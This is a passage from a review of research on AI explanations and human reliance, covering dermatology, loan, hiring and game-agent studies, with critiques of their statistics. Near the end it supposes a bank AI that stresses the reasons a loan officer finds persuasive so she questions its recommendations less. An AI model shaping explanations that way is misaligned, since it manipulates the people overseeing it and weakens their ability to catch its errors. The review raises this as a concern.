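Overall accuracy also does not show which mistakes the AI prevented. The AI improved people's judgements of harmless moles by about 11 points. Half the photographs showed melanoma, so the average gain of 6 points implies that people became only about one point better at recognising melanoma. For someone using such a tool at home, the main benefit would be fewer false alarms.

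### Did the physicians resist the AI's errors?

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, which was to name up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. The AI was right on about 80% of the photographs. Without its help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's answer alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the answer with written reasons raised it by 17.7, but the difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.268).

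Wrong answers from the AI hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians check an explanation against what they know, while lay people use it to form an opinion. That is plausible, but the result is weak evidence for it, because the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time and their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed the AI without becoming less accurate. The mole task had only two possible answers, so every switch to a wrong answer lowered accuracy.

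The physicians also made limited use of the AI's right answers. With its help, their first diagnosis was right about a third of the time, and at least one of their three diagnoses was right about 60% of the time. If they had copied the AI, their first diagnosis would have been right in about 80% of cases. Some of their apparent resistance to the AI's errors may therefore have been general caution.

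Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two experiments are not directly comparable, so they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. More of the students were "deferential", which the researchers define as getting wrong every case the AI got wrong. But students who ignored the AI and made their own mistakes on those cases would also count as deferential, so the difference may arise because the students knew less. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate before they saw the AI's answers (65.8% against 72.5%).

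The results for confidence are better evidence that the two audiences differ. Among physicians who saw written reasons, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. A stronger correlation could help a physician decide when to refer a patient to a specialist. When the AI was wrong, written reasons also kept physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy than the other formats did, but they had the opposite effect on lay people. Each of the eight conditions had only about 19 physicians, so these estimates are uncertain.

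Even physicians may defer more if they see the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, calls this a weak point in their resistance. When the answer came with written reasons, showing it first raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points. The groups were so small that this is a difference of about four people, and the order did not significantly affect final accuracy.

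Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that explanations can help physicians. They tested several formats for explaining a language model's diagnoses, and physicians who saw step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis alone, by a reported 7.2% (p = 0.040). The results may differ because the explanations had different content. GPT-4V listed a few visible signs supporting a diagnosis, whereas step-by-step reasoning may let a physician find the step that went wrong.

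### Knowing about AI

Knowing how AI works is different from knowing the subject it is used for. *The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared people with and without a background in AI. Participants watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for trapped space explorers. The robots took identical actions but explained them differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one only stated what it was doing, and one displayed the numbers that determined its choice. These numbers were estimates of how useful each action would be, and they didn't show why it would be useful.

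In the study by Ehsan and colleagues, people with and without an AI background both trusted the numbers more than they should have, though for different reasons, and those with the background were more prone to this. In the student dropout study by Spillner and colleagues, written explanations mainly swayed people without AI experience. The two findings don't contradict each other, because Ehsan and colleagues measured impressions of the robots, such as how intelligent they seemed, and not decisions. Together, the results suggest that a technical background protects people from being swayed by some kinds of explanation but not others.

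Different readers can also interpret the same system-level statement differently. Ehsan and colleagues cite a workplace study in which business analysts took an AI's accuracy score as a measure of its overall quality, while data scientists also used it to judge what types of errors the system made. If the bank states that its AI is right 90% of the time, a loan officer may take this as a measure of how good the AI is, while a developer may ask whether the errors are mostly wrongful refusals or bad loans.

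### Enjoying effortful thought

Psychologists use the term "need for cognition" for how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, tested whether people who score high on it study explanations carefully and catch more errors. They reanalysed two of their earlier experiments, in which 146 people judged loan applications and 96 screened job candidates.

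All participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw how much each input had contributed to the recommendation. Others saw what Cau and Spano call a model-centric explanation, meant to describe the model's logic more broadly. For the loans, however, this was a rule from Anchor, which also explains a single answer, so the study does not strictly compare per-answer explanations with system-level statements.

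When the AI was right, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high for people who saw input contributions as for people who saw model-centric explanations. The AI's confidence had a larger effect, with odds about 2.8 times as high when confidence was high as when it was low. Because this analysis covered only cases where the AI was right, anyone who accepted its answer was correct. Both results may therefore only show that people became more willing to agree with the AI, though Cau and Spano treat them as better decisions.

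When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the better explanation format depended on a person's need for cognition, or how much they enjoy thinking. Among people with a low need for cognition, 28% copied the wrong answer when given a model-centric explanation and 11% when given input contributions. Among people with a high need for cognition, the figures were 17% and 24%. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking used the detailed material to make sense of a bad answer, although the experiments did not test this.

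This reversal is the most direct evidence here for matching explanations to personality, but it comes from 133 decisions and was barely significant (p = 0.041). If the decisions were split evenly among the four groups, the two differences are about six decisions and two decisions. The percentages are also uncertain, because the paper's statistical model implies that people with a low need for cognition copied about 81% and 62% of these wrong answers in the hiring task, far more than 28% and 11%.

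### What tailoring has to beat

Xu and colleagues call a one-size-fits-all approach to medical explanations "potentially hazardous" and recommend adapting them to the user's expertise. Their experiments don't test that advice, because GPT-4V had separate instructions for lay and medical readers, and no group saw explanations tailored to the other audience. The study does show that an explanation written for lay people can still mislead them.

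Xu and colleagues also suggest showing the public similar photographs, because these encourage people to compare cases. In their study, when the AI was wrong, similar photographs did less harm than written reasons but more harm than the answer alone.

Tailored explanations should be compared with the best single explanation, not with an average or poor one. The table uses Cau and Spano's percentages to show how much the choice of comparison matters if half of the users have a high need for cognition. It gives the share of wrong, low-confidence answers that people would copy.

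| Who sees which explanation | Low need for cognition | High need for cognition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees model-centric explanations | 28% | 17% | 22.5% |
| Everyone sees input contributions | 11% | 24% | 17.5% |
| Each group sees the format that suits it | 11% | 17% | 14% |

Tailoring beats the worse single format by 8.5 points but the better one by only 3.5. The system must also know which group each user belongs to. If a questionnaire misclassifies a quarter of each group, the average rises to 17% and almost all of the advantage disappears. Tailoring could also have a drawback, because people with a high need for cognition would lose the format that made people more likely to accept right answers.

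### One redesign for everyone

Designers can improve the explanation that everybody sees instead of giving each user a different one. *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an AI agent that played an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe. For each square, the agent estimated its chances of winning, losing or drawing if it moved there, and charts showed the resulting scores.

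The agent's developers examined the charts from the point of view of "Abi", an invented user who avoids risk, has little confidence with technology, reads everything before acting, and prefers to learn step by step. Abi comes from GenderMag, a method for finding features that suit some ways of solving problems better than others. Abi's traits are statistically more common among women. The redesigned version had 13 changes, such as exact percentages and a list of the agent's five best moves.

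Of the 69 participants, 34 used the original version and 35 the redesigned one. The researchers scored participants' written comments on how the agent worked, adding points for correct ideas and subtracting points for mistaken ones. The redesign raised the average score from 109.12 to 129.06. People who used the redesigned version were more likely to notice, for example, that the agent ignored its opponent's moves.

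The difference was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.0489), which assumes that the redesign could not do harm. The scoring may also have rewarded people for writing more. The points for all six correct ideas add up to 52, so an average of 129 is possible only if people earned points repeatedly for the same idea. The redesign made people engage more with the explanations, so some of the gain could come from longer or more frequent comments. The redesign did not improve people's predictions of the agent's moves.

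### Near misses and problem-solving styles

Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, looked more closely at the predictions from the same 69 people. An ordinary prediction test counts every wrong guess as equally wrong. They instead measured how much worse the guessed move was in the agent's own estimation:

prediction error = |score of the agent's move − score of the predicted move|

A move's score is the agent's estimated chance of winning minus its chance of losing, in percentage points. Suppose the agent chooses a move with a score of 60. Someone who predicted a move that scored 58 has an error of 2, and someone who predicted one that scored −40 has an error of 100. The first person has probably understood the agent much better, but an ordinary test marks both predictions wrong.

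With this measure, the two versions differed visibly on 6 of the 17 predictions, compared with only one under right-or-wrong scoring. The list of the five best moves accounted for much of this difference. It helped on three predictions, when the game continued much as before and the agent's next move was likely to be on the previous list. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game, and people who relied on the old list made worse predictions. More than a third of the people who had the list praised it.

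The researchers then compared people who resembled Abi with the rest. On one move, the redesign misled both groups, especially people unlike Abi. On another, it harmed only people like Abi. It helped both groups on a third move and only people like Abi on a fourth. The state of the game therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the person's style, which is a problem for any system that chooses one format for each user and keeps it. But splitting 69 people by version and style left small groups, the 17 predictions meant many comparisons, and Hamid and colleagues mostly judged the differences by eye, so some of these patterns are probably chance.

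### Fitting an explanation to what someone thinks

Designers can also tailor an explanation to a user's questions or beliefs instead of a general trait. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi built a chatbot that corrected misreadings as people's questions revealed them. Their study provides the best evidence among those reviewed here that tailoring an explanation improves understanding. But no group read the same corrections as fixed text, so the content of the corrections may have helped more than the tailoring.

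An explanation that fits a person's beliefs can also be more persuasive without being more informative. In the photograph study by Yang, Folke and Shafto, people seemed to judge an explanation by how closely it resembled the one they would have given. A system with data on which reasons a user finds convincing could give those reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones. A 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, with 167 people and three tasks, found that explanations matched to a user's own criteria could steer decisions. This influence improves decisions only if it leads people towards right answers more than wrong ones.

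Suppose the bank's AI learns that the loan officer cares most about steady employment. It could mention every gap in an applicant's work history, even gaps that had little effect on its recommendation. Each statement might be true, but she would have less reason to doubt the recommendation and would know less about how the AI reached it.

The bank could instead show each person information they can check. The applicant would see the income the AI used, and the officer would see the missed payments, which she can look up in the bank's records. Neither check depends on whether the explanation matches what the person already believes.
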